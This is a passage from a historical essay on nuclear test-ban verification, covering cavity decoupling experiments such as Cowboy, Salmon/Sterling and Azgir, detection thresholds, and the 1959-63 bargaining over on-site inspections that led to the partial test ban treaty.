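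Historians differ on how the argument ended. In Barth's account, the Soviet side dismissed the theory as speculation and an act of faith. Richards and Zavales write that after several meetings the Soviet scientists conceded that it was valid in theory but said nobody had proved it would work in practice. That was a reasonable position in December 1959, when the only experimental support came from the British, who had set off several small TNT charges in cavities that summer and found results that seemed to fit Latter's theory.

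### Cowboy

The United States then ran its own series, Cowboy, with chemical explosives in two spherical cavities in salt, 12 and 30 feet across. The charges weighed between 20 and 2,000 pounds. The published dates for Cowboy range from 1959 to 1961, but Latter was already describing the results at a conference in mid-March 1960.

The Cowboy tests showed that a cavity could, in principle, muffle an explosion. A tamped charge in salt produced a signal about 120 times as large as that from the same charge in a cavity big enough that the salt deformed only elastically. Goubkin and Sadovsky had been wrong on this point, as had Bethe in 1958.

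Latter still kept 300 as his best estimate. He argued that 120 was the ratio of a tamped explosion in salt to one in a salt cavity, while 300 compared a tamped explosion in tuff with one in a salt cavity. The two figures would agree if a tamped explosion gave a signal two or three times weaker in salt than in tuff. He inferred this difference from the gap between his prediction and the result, and offered no separate measurement of it. The strong signals from GNOME were later evidence against it. Part of their strength may have come from the path the waves took, but they gave no reason to raise Cowboy's figure of 120, and some reason to lower it.

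The experimenters also tested charges that were too large for the cavity. Some physicists had guessed that decoupling would vanish once the rock passed its elastic limit. A 1,000-pound charge in the smaller cavity exceeded that limit about fifteenfold, yet the decoupling factor fell only from 120 to about 30. With 2,000 pounds it fell by another half. Latter concluded from this that a cheater needed no margin of safety. He wrote that a state could hide 20 kilotons from the Geneva network in a cavity suitable for only 1 or 2 kilotons by the elastic rule, and that cavities of this size already existed. He also expected nuclear explosions to be decoupled at least as well as chemical ones under these conditions.

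### Salmon, Sterling and Azgir

The first nuclear test of the theory took place in the Tatum salt dome in southern Mississippi. On 22 October 1964 the United States set off Salmon, a tamped explosion of 5.3 kilotons, which left a cavity in the salt. According to the Nuclear Museum, seismic stations on the East Coast recorded waves four to six times stronger than scientists had expected, another sign that they had underestimated how well explosions in salt generate or transmit waves.

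On 3 December 1966 a much smaller device, Sterling, exploded inside the cavity with a yield of 0.38 kilotons. *Seismic Measurements of Explosions in the Tatum Salt Dome, Mississippi* (Borcherdt, Healy and colleagues, 1967) describes a design that compared Sterling with Salmon and with a chemical explosion in a nearby drill hole. The decoupling factor was about 72, whereas a calculation made just before the test had predicted 125.

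Most later estimates of how large an explosion a cheater could hide start from that figure of roughly 70. A reanalysis in 1990 found that Sterling had been nearly fully decoupled and that a larger cavity would not have raised the factor, so 70 is close to the maximum in salt. That is less than a quarter of the factor Latter had predicted and seven times the Berkner panel's prediction.

The decoupling factor also depends on which vibrations one measures. *Experimental spectral analysis of SALMON/STERLING decoupling* reports that, at a station 27 kilometres away, the P-waves from Salmon were 17 times as large as those from Sterling at 25 cycles a second, while the surface waves were about 100 times as large. These ratios show that a cavity muffles fast vibrations less than slow ones, but they are not decoupling factors, because Salmon had fourteen times Sterling's yield.

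Soviet scientists supplied the best evidence on larger explosions. They set off 64 kilotons in a salt dome at Azgir in Kazakhstan, then used the resulting cavity for a test of 8 to 10 kilotons. *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt* dates the two explosions to 22 December 1971 and 29 March 1976. Their magnitudes were 6.06 and 4.06, so the waves from the later test were 100 times smaller. If amplitude is proportional to yield, the difference in yield accounts for a factor of 6.4 to 8. The cavity accounts for the rest, a factor that the National Research Council puts at 12 to 15.

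This result counts heavily against Latter's claim that decoupling fades only gradually. A 64-kiloton explosion in salt leaves a cavity big enough to fully decouple about 3 to 5 kilotons, so the 1976 test was roughly two to three times too large for its cavity. Its decoupling factor was about a fifth of Sterling's, whereas exceeding the limit fifteenfold in Cowboy had reduced the factor only fourfold. Computer models that scientists had adjusted to reproduce Sterling also did badly, giving a factor of 50 to 65 for Azgir. Stations as far away as Canada recorded the 1976 explosion, and news reports at the time identified it as a decoupled nuclear test.

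There is very little other nuclear evidence. The United States fired a small device called Mill Yard in a cavity in soft Nevada rock in 1985, but analysts disagree about how much the cavity reduced its signal. The National Research Council found the lack of evidence surprising, because for fifty years people had cited decoupling as one of the main obstacles to verifying a ban. During decades of underground testing, the United States did not consider nuclear tests of the idea important enough to pay for, except at very small yields, and its laboratories never found out how well a cavity would hide an explosion of several kilotons.

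### The Nevada tunnel experiments

On 30 September 2026, almost sixty years after Sterling, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for American nuclear weapons, set off a chemical explosion in a tunnel at the Nevada site. Researchers recorded ground motion, low-frequency sound and electromagnetic signals, and added tracers to the explosive to follow the gas it released. NNSA (2026) said that the experiment was meant especially to improve the detection of decoupled explosions. The United States accuses China of having carried out a test of this type in 2020, an accusation that China called "entirely unfounded", according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

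*A multi-Physics Experiment for Low-Yield Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Myers, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) describes the plan for the wider series: three explosions with identical charges in the same tunnel complex, one coupled, one fully decoupled and one partly decoupled. The coupled shot took place on 18 October 2023. The plan put the fully decoupled shot in 2026 and the partly decoupled one in 2027, so the September experiment was probably the fully decoupled shot, though NNSA did not say which shot it was.

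Using the same charge in the same rock lets researchers attribute most of the difference between signals to the cavity, an advantage they didn't have with Salmon and Sterling. The Nevada rock is tuff, and the highest decoupling factors all come from salt. The National Research Council reports factors of only 20 to 40 for chemical explosions of up to about 10 tons in hard rock. NNSA gave neither the size of the charge nor a decoupling factor when it announced the September experiment. Applying the experiment's decoupling factor to nuclear explosions will take some judgement, because chemical explosives store energy far less densely.

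The Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions* (2024) gives the yield of the 2023 coupled shot as 16.3 tons of TNT equivalent. A 1-kiloton explosion would appear to have about the same yield if its signal were reduced 70-fold. Seismometers recorded the coupled shot to a distance of at least 300 kilometres.

### What a 70-fold reduction would hide

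A cavity that cuts the amplitude 70-fold lowers the magnitude by about 1.85 units, the logarithm of 70, whatever the yield. Suppose that the explosion takes place in rock like that of the Balapan test area, where *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*, and that a distant network detects events down to magnitude 3.25, the middle of the range of 3 to 3.5 that Richards and Zavales give for later networks.

Some writers divide the yield by 70 instead. Péczeli and Goodwin, for instance, get an apparent yield of about 15 tons for a 1-kiloton explosion. The table shows the magnitudes that the Balapan formula gives with each method.

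| Yield | Tamped explosion | Amplitude divided by 70 | Yield divided by 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 4.45 | 2.60 | 3.07 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.97 | 3.12 | 3.59 |
| 10 kilotons | 5.20 | 3.35 | 3.82 |

If the amplitude is divided by 70, the network misses the 1- and 5-kiloton explosions but detects the 10-kiloton one, and the largest explosion it misses is about 7 kilotons. If the yield is divided by 70 instead, the network misses only the 1-kiloton explosion, and the limit falls to about 1.8 kilotons. An arms-control debater who accepted all the measurements could therefore still change the limit by a factor of about four by choosing which quantity to divide.

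The discrepancy comes from the slope of the formula. With a slope of 0.75, dividing the yield by 70 lowers the magnitude by only 0.75 × 1.85, or about 1.4 units, a 24-fold reduction in amplitude. At Sterling, seismologists measured a reduction in the waves, so the amplitude column applies the factor correctly.

Dividing the yield is valid if the slope is 1, because amplitude is then proportional to yield. The National Research Council uses this slope for small explosions, with *m* = 4.45 + 1.0 log *Y* in regions that transmit waves well. The last column uses a slope of 0.75, which describes full-sized weapon tests and should not be applied to explosions as small as 15 tons. With a slope of 1 throughout, both methods give magnitudes of 2.60, 3.30 and 3.60, and the limit is about 4.5 kilotons. The muffled 5-kiloton explosion is just below the network's limit by one formula and just above it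 by the other, so the calculation can't determine whether the network would detect it.

The explosions at Azgir were deeper than usual, which weakened their signals by about 0.2 magnitude units. The Council therefore estimates slightly lower magnitudes there, 2.4 for a fully decoupled one-kiloton explosion and 3.4 for a ten-kiloton one.

All these figures concern detection, which is easier than identification. On the other hand, they favour the cheater by assuming that a cheater can achieve Sterling's factor at many times Sterling's yield and that monitors rely on low-frequency vibrations. The calculated factor for a fully decoupled explosion of 10 kilotons falls from about 70 at low frequencies to about 15 at ten cycles a second. Stations within several hundred kilometres can often record the higher frequencies where the crust transmits them well, as it does in most of Russia and all of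 North Korea. These stations can therefore offset part of the muffling.

### The practical objections

Latter's critics in later decades accepted that a cavity muffles an explosion and asked whether anyone could make and use one in secret.

Published figures for the size of the cavity differ. The National Research Council gives a radius of about 25 metres for a fully decoupled kiloton in salt, and cites an estimate of 20 metres for hard rock which it thinks too small. Péczeli and Goodwin give a radius of about 50 metres, which means roughly eight times the volume of the Council's cavity in salt. They think a 25-metre cavity would achieve only about a tenfold reduction, whereas the Council would expect a factor near 70 in salt. The Council scaled its radius from the measurements at Sterling. Péczeli and Goodwin give no source for their 50 metres, which may be a diameter mistaken for a radius.

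Even the smaller figure means removing about 65,000 cubic metres of material, and the volume grows in proportion to the yield. This is why the detection threshold can't simply be multiplied by 70 to find the largest test that could be hidden. The Council calls the claim that a cavity would make a 70-kiloton test look like a 1-kiloton test "doubly false", because no one could fully decouple 70 kilotons and the monitoring network would detect a 1-kiloton signal with high confidence anyway. Experts generally regard the method as impractical above 10 kilotons, although Latter's engineers had spoken of 100.

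A cheater could not secretly copy the Mississippi experiment either, because a tamped explosion in salt must be 14 to 20 times as large as a test to leave a cavity that would fully decouple it. To hide a 1-kiloton test, a state would first have to set off an explosion of at least 14 kilotons, which monitors would detect. Monitors already know where to find the cavities of any useful size left by Soviet explosions, and those regions have so few earthquakes that any seismic event would attract attention. All eight of the cavities that could fully decouple a kiloton or more are in Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan, so Russia lost them when the Soviet Union broke up.

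That leaves mining, and there is no nuclear experience with it. The Council knows of no decoupled nuclear test in a mined salt cavity. Salmon created the cavity used for Sterling, although Péczeli and Goodwin write that both tests took place in a solution-mined cavity. Miners who dissolve salt with water have to dispose of brine several times the cavity's volume. Most existing test sites are in hard rock, where miners would have to hide the rubble, which is probably more difficult than disposing of brine. The ground above the cavity may also sink enough for radar satellites to measure.

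Radioactive gas could also reveal a decoupled test. The explosion doesn't melt the surrounding rock as a tamped one does, so the methods testers developed for sealing in ordinary explosions are of little help. Cracks in hard rock don't heal, and gas could escape along them. When workers ventilated the Mill Yard tunnel, they released 5.9 curies of radioactivity into the air. Monitoring stations can now detect much lower concentrations of xenon, a gas that fission produces, than they could when the treaty opened for signature.

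Latter's calculation addressed only ground motion, but a cheater must avoid every kind of detection at once. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) lists radioactive, optical, electromagnetic and acoustic signals as well as seismic ones. Satellites may also detect the construction, and someone on the project may disclose it.

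These objections apply most to an inexperienced state that wants to test several kilotons, and much less to an advanced nuclear power that can learn what it needs from a fraction of a kiloton. Péczeli and Goodwin accept that an advanced power might manage full decoupling. Citing an interview with George Miller, a former director of Livermore, they add that Russian weapons experts said in the 1990s that anything undetectable was allowed. But they note that monitors can compare new signals with records of earlier explosions at the same place, which at known test sites should reveal even a decoupled test of a few hundred tons. They conclude that decoupling is not as simple or as sure as Senator Jon Kyl suggested in the 1999 debate.

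Each additional test also raises a cheater's risk of being caught. The National Research Council calculates that a state with a 90 percent chance of escaping detection each time has an 81 percent chance of getting away with two tests and 73 percent with three. Weapons programmes have usually needed several tests to gain confidence in a design. The Council concedes that a single test may sometimes be worth the risk, for example to confirm the repair of a faulty warhead or to prove a country's first bomb.

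### The limits of credible evasion

In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences judged that nobody could confidently hide an explosion larger than 1 or 2 kilotons from a complete monitoring network. Ten years later the National Research Council considered both decoupling and "mine masking", in which a state hides a nuclear test among large mining blasts. It found these methods credible only below a few kilotons worldwide, and only up to a few hundred tons at well-monitored locations. It named Russia and China as the states most capable of succeeding.

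Mine masking is less promising than the amount of explosive used in mining suggests. In the former Soviet Union, firing mining charges in sequence typically weakened the seismic signal by a factor of 30 to 100. A nuclear explosion releases its energy all at once, so it would stand out unless it was small.

The worldwide limit sounds looser than the 2002 limit, although the Council thought that better monitoring had made evasion harder since then. In an appendix, its seismologists argued more firmly that decoupled tests of 1 to 10 kilotons, with factors of 50 to 100, were not credible for the countries that concern the United States, and that existing networks would probably detect them. For hard rock, they thought a cautious cheater would have to assume a factor of no more than 10 to 20 and stay below half a kiloton. The two assessments differ partly because the worldwide limit is based on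 what is physically possible somewhere in the world, while the appendix concerns what a particular government could count on.

The seismologists also examined two Soviet explosions that one analyst had described as evasive tests in mines. The first, of 2.1 kilotons, took place on the Kola Peninsula in 1972. Forty-seven stations recorded it at magnitude 4.6, about what a tamped explosion of that size should produce. The second, of a third of a kiloton, took place in a Ukrainian coal mine in 1979, and a group of instruments in Norway recorded it at magnitude 3.3. Its signal was about a third as strong as the same explosion would have produced in hard rock, and the seismologists attributed the difference to the soft rock around it.

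The Council's report did not end the dispute. Within weeks, the Heritage Foundation hosted a discussion among defence experts who remained sceptical of the treaty, including C. Paul Robinson, a former director of Sandia, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore. It published the discussion as *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Robinson, Foster and Scheber, 2012). The Council had also found that evasive tests within its limits were unlikely to require the United States to resume testing. That finding goes beyond seismology, because it depends on what Russia or China could gain from tests of a few hundred tons, which measurements in a salt dome cannot show.

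## On-site inspections and the partial ban of 1963

By the end of 1959 American officials wanted inspectors to investigate events that instruments could not identify, so negotiators had to agree on how many visits a year each side would allow. That number depends partly on how many events stay unidentified, which seismologists could estimate, but also on what share of those events inspectors must visit to deter a cheater, which cannot be measured with instruments.

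### How doubt became a number

American officials initially considered very large numbers of inspections. In June 1959 the Committee of Principals, the small group of senior officials who shaped test-ban policy, discussed a budget of 100 a year, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. In July George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's new science adviser, told the President that the Soviet Union had about 1,715 seismic events a year as large as a half-kiloton explosion. Unless inspectors visited all of them, he said, they had a negligible chance of catching even one of a series of tests below 5 kilotons. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests". Kistiakowsky's figure, like Romney's testimony in January, rested on inflated earthquake counts.

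In May 1959 Khrushchev had proposed fixing the number of on-site inspections in advance. He thought a small number would be enough, because the mere possibility of an inspection would have a "sobering effect". In July a Soviet deputy premier, Frol Kozlov, told the governor of Michigan that Moscow might accept three a year. The Soviet Union said that the number should be a political decision, while the United States and Britain said that it should be based on science. Jacobson and Stein consider this mainly an argument about how large the number should be. The Western governments had no number of their own yet, and the appeal to science gave them grounds for asking for more than three. Eisenhower's view of deterrence was close to Khrushchev's. His acting Secretary of State, Christian Herter, had told the other Principals in March that the President wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence".

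On 11 February 1960, the United States proposed banning tests in the atmosphere and under water, as well as all underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75. American scientists estimated that this magnitude corresponded to about 20 kilotons. They now thought the Geneva network could reliably identify explosions above roughly that yield, so the threshold had some basis in seismology, though a weak one.

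Under the quota, inspectors would visit a fixed share of the unidentified events above the threshold. Richards and Zavales give the share as 30 percent and the documents in Burr and Montford's collection give it as 20 percent, but both sources give a total of about 20 visits a year in the Soviet Union. At 20 percent, that total implies 100 unidentified events a year, which was the American estimate for all shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75. The 20 percent figure therefore implies that the network would have identified none of them. Neither source gives a calculation behind the percentage. Richards and Zavales say only that those who proposed it felt it would be enough to deter cheating.

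On 19 March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold, on condition that both sides also stopped smaller tests while their scientists worked together on detection. Eisenhower agreed to a short moratorium. He and Macmillan, the British prime minister, expected to settle its length and the number of inspections with Khrushchev at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed. The Soviet Union formally offered three inspections on 26 July.

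Nobody knew in 1960 how unequal the magnitude 4.75 threshold was. It later turned out to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada tuff and about 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet site. The Soviet Union had accepted a limit that would have held its own tests to about a quarter of the yield allowed for American ones.

The two positions then moved as follows.

| Date | American position (inspections a year in the Soviet Union) | Soviet position |
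|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| May 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 to 3 |
| July 1963 | 7 | none |

The Soviet Union never based its proposed number of on-site inspections on seismology. The United States lowered its own number partly because estimates of how many earthquakes occurred had fallen, and partly because Kennedy wanted a treaty.

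### What the Vela programme found

The new earthquake estimates came from Vela, a research programme that the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency set up on the advice of the Berkner panel. The panel had suggested spending about $18 million a year to improve seismology, roughly 25 times what the field had been getting. Vela funded a worldwide network of about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States, which the US Coast and Geodetic Survey equipped with standard seismographs. Before that, seismologists had worked from paper records that seldom left the observatories that made them. The network's earthquake data later gave important support to the theory that the Earth's crust consists of moving plates.

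Expectations were modest at first. In the 1961 *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 2*, Fisk assumed that Vela's research would succeed within three years. On that assumption, he expected a 60 to 90 percent chance of detecting an underground explosion of 1 to 2 kilotons in the Soviet Union or China, but only a small chance of identifying even large earthquakes.

Detection soon improved with practical experience. The Soviet Union fired its first underground nuclear test, with a magnitude of about 4.8, on 11 October 1961, and six stations of the new network and one in Sweden recorded it. When a larger test followed on 2 February 1962, the Atomic Energy Commission announced it the same day. Vela researchers also found that placing a seismometer in a deep borehole made signals five to ten times clearer against the noise. An instrument array at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, built to the 1958 Geneva specification,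 could detect events of magnitude 4 from more than 2,000 miles away but could not yet identify them reliably.

The most important finding for inspections was that the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 fell from 100 to about 40 a year. According to Burr and Montford, the Soviet side had been right to challenge the old figures in 1959, and some Air Force scientists had also had doubts. But the Air Force's work was so highly classified that no one discovered the error for several years.

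The Gnome explosion, set off in New Mexico salt in December 1961, produced stronger signals than test-ban supporters had expected, but it also gave opponents a new argument. Seismologists need to know how fast waves travel to locate an event from their arrival times, and they had assumed that speeds were much the same everywhere. Gnome showed that speeds in the crust differ from region to region. The usual calculation placed the explosion about 130 kilometres underground, though it was only about 350 metres deep, so analysts who did not know about the test would have classed it as an earthquake.

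The error would have been especially serious under the inspection rules that the Soviet Union proposed in February 1960. Those rules exempted any event deeper than 60 kilometres and confined inspectors to 200 square kilometres, equivalent to a circle with a radius of 8 kilometres. Gnome's calculated depth alone would have exempted it from inspection, and its actual site lay outside the area inspectors could have searched. Seismologists could correct for the differences in wave speed once they had measured them, but measuring them in the Soviet Union required explosions there at known places and times. Gnome was therefore good evidence against narrow inspection rules, but weaker evidence that seismology could never verify a test ban.

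The Defense Department released Vela's preliminary results on 7 July 1962. A week later Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, reportedly told journalists at Geneva airport that control stations inside the Soviet Union might now be unnecessary. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that Secretary of State Dean Rusk sent Dean a correction the same day. Rusk wrote that the results were promising but had not led to any decision to give up the stations or reduce the number of inspections. Holifield and Jackson, both members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, wrote in *Letter from Rep. Holifield and Sen. Jackson to President Kennedy, July 25* that they saw no significant breakthrough and thought the new knowledge too preliminary to justify a change of position at Geneva.

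Caution was reasonable, since the researchers had called the results preliminary. But the government had been less cautious in January 1959, when it asked the Soviet Union to reconsider the entire Geneva system on the evidence of two explosions. It soon abandoned this double standard, and on 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a comprehensive treaty with fewer inspections than the 12 to 20 they had previously sought, though they did not specify a number.

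The number of inspections that Vela's data supported depended on how small a test the treaty was meant to catch. By 1962 measurement had cut the number of unidentified events that American officials expected in the Soviet Union above magnitude 4.75 to 10 to 15 a year, a fraction of the earlier estimate. Under the 1960 rule of 20 or 30 percent, that meant two to five inspections, about what the Soviet Union had offered. By then, however, the United States had dropped the threshold and wanted to ban underground tests of every size. Its scientists expected about 75 unidentified events a year above magnitude 4.0, which meant 15 to 22 inspections under the same rule.

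### Seven against three

In the autumn of 1962 three American and three Soviet scientists suggested using sealed automatic seismographs, soon nicknamed black boxes, to monitor the Soviet Union without foreign staff. Moscow took up the idea and proposed three sites. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had to judge whether the boxes could replace inspections. In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, he told Kennedy that 100 of them might reduce the unidentified events above magnitude 4.0 from 75 a year to about 20, and that six to ten well-placed ones might achieve half that improvement. He called the 20 a best guess, because nobody had enough close-range records of Soviet earthquakes.

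These estimates allow a rough calculation of what an inspection was worth. Suppose that the Soviet Union carried out one secret test a year, that its signal looked like the other unidentified events, and that inspectors chose which events to visit at random. Their chance of visiting the right place would have been:

| Black boxes | Unidentified earthquakes a year | Seven inspections | Three inspections |
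|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 9% | 4% |
| Six to ten | about 48 | 14% | 6% |
| 100 | 20 | 33% | 14% |

Three inspections with 100 black boxes would have given better odds than seven inspections with none. But Wiesner advised against proposing that many boxes, because the Soviet Union might install them in a way that distorted their signals, and because checking 100 stations would mean more foreign access than the inspections themselves. He thought ten or fewer inspections acceptable, but could not imagine fewer than three being reasonable under any system.

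The odds in the table are too low in one respect, since inspectors would have used satellites, agents and geography to choose their sites. But they are too high in assuming that inspectors who reached the right place would find proof. Nobody knew how likely that was, even as both governments bargained over how many inspections to allow. Harold Brown, who had helped to design the Geneva network, had written in December 1959 that an inspection's chance of success was "very small", and British scientists had doubted a more hopeful American estimate the same year.

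A misunderstanding made the bargaining worse. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections, because he understood that this would satisfy the United States. He cited an October conversation between Dean and the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov. Dean denied naming such a number, and the American interpreter supported him. Soviet delegates also said that Wiesner had told Fedorov that two or three would open the way to an agreement. Jacobson and Stein point out that Western delegates never denied this second account, and that some American officials conceded there had been an honest misunderstanding. Kennedy replied on 28 December that the United States still needed eight to ten.

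In February 1963 William Foster, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Kuznetsov that the United States would accept seven on-site inspections. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was reportedly willing to accept six, Wiesner thought five gave adequate security, and according to Burr and Montford, Kennedy had authorised Foster to settle at five. Khrushchev would not go above three, and in March he told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one".

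Foster argued that a quota of three inspections a year was too low in practice. To deter cheating late in the year, he said, a government would have to keep one or two inspections in reserve until December, so it could use only one for most of the year. This argument supports a quota above three, but not seven in particular. Senator Hubert Humphrey was more direct, telling other delegates that the Senate would not ratify a treaty with only three.

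The two sides never began serious talks on how an inspection would work. The Americans proposed teams led by the inspecting side, with six weeks to search an area of up to 500 square kilometres. They refused to set the number of inspections until the Soviet Union discussed such details, and the Soviet delegates refused to discuss them until the West accepted the Soviet number.

### Comparing surface waves with P-waves

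Seismologists were meanwhile learning to compare surface waves with P-waves, the method that would later resolve most doubtful events. An explosion is almost instantaneous and comes from a small source. An earthquake generally puts more of its energy into slow surface waves, because a fault slips over a longer distance and takes more time. Analysts calculate one magnitude from the P-waves (*m*<sub>b</sub>) and another from the surface waves (*M*<sub>s</sub>). If *M*<sub>s</sub> is unusually low for an event's *m*<sub>b</sub>, the event was probably an explosion.

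In 1962 Don Leet, a Harvard seismologist who had studied quarry blasts, noticed that records of nuclear explosions often showed a strong P-wave and no S-wave. This "lonesome P" proved unreliable as a sign of an explosion, because many explosions do produce S-waves. In June 1963 James Brune and two colleagues published a comparison of more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions in California and Nevada. Among events whose short-period waves were the same size, most of the earthquakes had surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest from any explosion.

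Later work showed that the difference could be much greater. For an American underground test in the Aleutian Islands, seismologists measured an *M*<sub>s</sub> of 3.9, where an earthquake with the same P-waves would have had about 6.1. This gap of 2.2 units means the test's surface waves were about 160 times smaller than the earthquake's would have been. The same group used the method to identify two events in southern Algeria as nuclear explosions. By 1971 a study of Nevada had found that the method still separated explosions from earthquakes below *m*<sub>b</sub> 4.

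Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. They cite a later study of events of magnitude 4.5 and above. Ninety percent of these events were more than 30 kilometres deep or more than 25 kilometres out to sea, which was enough to classify them as earthquakes, and all the rest could be identified by comparing the two magnitudes. Under a treaty with the 1960 threshold of 4.75, inspectors would have had almost no unidentified events to visit, although the standard network would have needed more stations in Europe and Asia.

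A ban without a threshold was harder to police because the surface waves of explosions below magnitude 4.5 were often too weak to measure. That magnitude corresponds to a little over 1 kiloton at the main Soviet test site and about 5 kilotons in Nevada tuff. Seismology also could not fully replace inspections, since only radioactive debris could prove that an explosion was nuclear.

### How Kennedy lost the comprehensive ban

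Kennedy also had to persuade the Senate that seven inspections were enough. On 31 January 1963 Edward Teller gave a paper to a group of influential Republican congressmen, warning that accepting the Soviet proposals would amount to an unpoliced moratorium. In 1958 he had compared a test ban to a contest between bootleggers and the police in which the bootlegger has the advantage. The Soviet Union's return to testing in September 1961, plainly after long preparation, made such warnings persuasive. Moscow had announced the resumption beforehand, however, so it was not evidence of secret testing. In late February the influential Democratic senators Richard Russell, Stuart Symington and Henry Jackson told Kennedy that they could not approve the comprehensive treaty as drafted.

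In March the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held six days of hearings on verification. Carl Romney testified that the proposed system's detection limit was about 1 kiloton in granite, 2 to 6 kilotons in tuff and 20 kilotons in alluvium. Jacobson and Stein write that the system would generally miss tests below these yields, while Richards and Zavales write that it would detect most tests down to them. Both descriptions are fair, but the first would worry a senator much more. Romney added that a cavity could muffle the signal by a factor of 200 or more, well above the 120 that American scientists had measured in the Cowboy experiments.

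The testimony on inspections was worse for the administration. Vela's scientists would say only that inspectors had some chance of identifying an underground explosion, and they could not estimate that chance. They admitted that a careful tester could probably avoid leaving proof. They had never tried an inspection in the field because they thought their techniques were too undeveloped.

Kennedy's officials replied that the detection limits were not absolute, because instruments would catch some smaller tests, and that even a modest risk of discovery would deter a government. They also argued that the risk of some cheating was acceptable because an unlimited arms race was more dangerous. McNamara had made this argument to his colleagues, and Kennedy stressed the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries.

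The administration did not have the votes for a comprehensive treaty. In May the staff of Senator Joseph Clark, who favoured a ban, counted at most 57 senators in support, ten short of the required two-thirds majority. Wiesner later wrote that he had reason to wonder whether the Senate would have accepted such a treaty with any number of inspections. A smaller step had much more support. On 27 May Senator Thomas Dodd, one of the sharpest critics of the comprehensive draft, proposed a ban on tests that contaminated the air or the oceans, which the United States could monitor without inspectors. Thirty-four senators, including Humphrey and Clark, sponsored his resolution.

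In the same months the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the draft comprehensive treaty was "not consistent with the national security". They objected that it banned tests too small to detect, which they thought the Soviet Union would carry out and the United States would not. They also considered seven inspections too few and the search area too small. Kennedy overruled them and kept a comprehensive ban as his first aim.

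On 14 June Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and said he would allow none. On 2 July, in East Berlin, he offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, for the first time without also asking for a halt to underground tests. The West had proposed a similar partial treaty in August 1962.

The talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. Averell Harriman for the United States and Lord Hailsham for Britain raised the comprehensive ban and offered safeguards against spying. Khrushchev compared the offer to a cat's promise to leave the food alone. The American delegation included one seismologist, Frank Press, but his hosts told him that every Soviet seismologist was out of town or busy. After a few days the Western delegates gave up on a comprehensive ban. The three governments initialled the partial treaty on 25 July.

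The treaty contains no provisions for verification. Each side relied on its own national technical means, even in space, where there was little evidence that they would work. Nitze's panel had reported in 1962 that tests in space would be difficult to detect, and Teller had called them a loophole "through which one could drive a herd of wild elephants". Jacobson and Stein note that the United States signed before basic parts of its system for detecting such tests were working. American scientists had come to think that secret tests far out in space would be too costly and difficult to tempt anyone. Nobody could say that about underground tests, but the example of space shows that the government did not insist on proven detection when it thought the incentive to cheat was small.

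### The ratification debate

Because the treaty needed no inspectors, its opponents had to object on other grounds. Teller told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that if senators consented to the treaty, they would "have given away the future safety of this country". He argued that the United States needed atmospheric tests to learn more about the effects of nuclear weapons, prove its warheads and develop a defence against missiles. John Foster, the director of Livermore, considered the treaty disadvantageous on technical and military grounds. General Thomas Power, who commanded the country's nuclear bombers and missiles, also opposed it.

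Other weapons scientists disagreed. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, said that he and most of his staff supported the treaty, provided that the government tested vigorously underground. Harold Brown and Herbert York, both former directors of Livermore, also supported it, as did Bethe, who regretted that it was not comprehensive. Brown was by then in charge of research at the Defense Department, and Jacobson and Stein suspect that having to choose between military projects every day had changed his outlook. Throughout the negotiations, Los Alamos had generally been more sympathetic to a ban than Livermore.

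Teller had a limited point about missile defence. In his 1962 *Memorandum from Kaysen to President Kennedy, January 5*, Carl Kaysen, a member of Kennedy's national security staff, had written that the best argument for atmospheric tests was what they might teach about designing and penetrating missile defences. But he thought that none of the tests then planned was critical to a pending decision, and he expected underground tests to answer most questions about protecting warheads.

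The Joint Chiefs' opinion mattered most to undecided senators. They supported the treaty on four conditions, which became known as the safeguards. Medalia (2009), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a report for Congress, gives the text:

- The United States would carry out "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests.
- It would maintain modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists.
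- It would keep the facilities needed to resume atmospheric tests promptly.
- It would improve its ability to monitor the treaty and to follow Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity.

Kennedy promised all four in a letter to the Senate's leaders, and Medalia credits his assurances with winning over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, and through him the Senate. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September 1963. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought Kennedy had won the Joint Chiefs' support "at a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament". Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

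The first safeguard committed the government to underground testing, which a comprehensive ban would have stopped. In 1971 the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy told Congress that underground tests since 1963 had made the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles far more effective than they would otherwise have been.

### Rival explanations

American doubts about identifying underground tests explain the demand for inspections, but only partly explain why the treaty left those tests out. By early 1963 the two governments were four inspections apart, and Kennedy was privately prepared to halve the gap.

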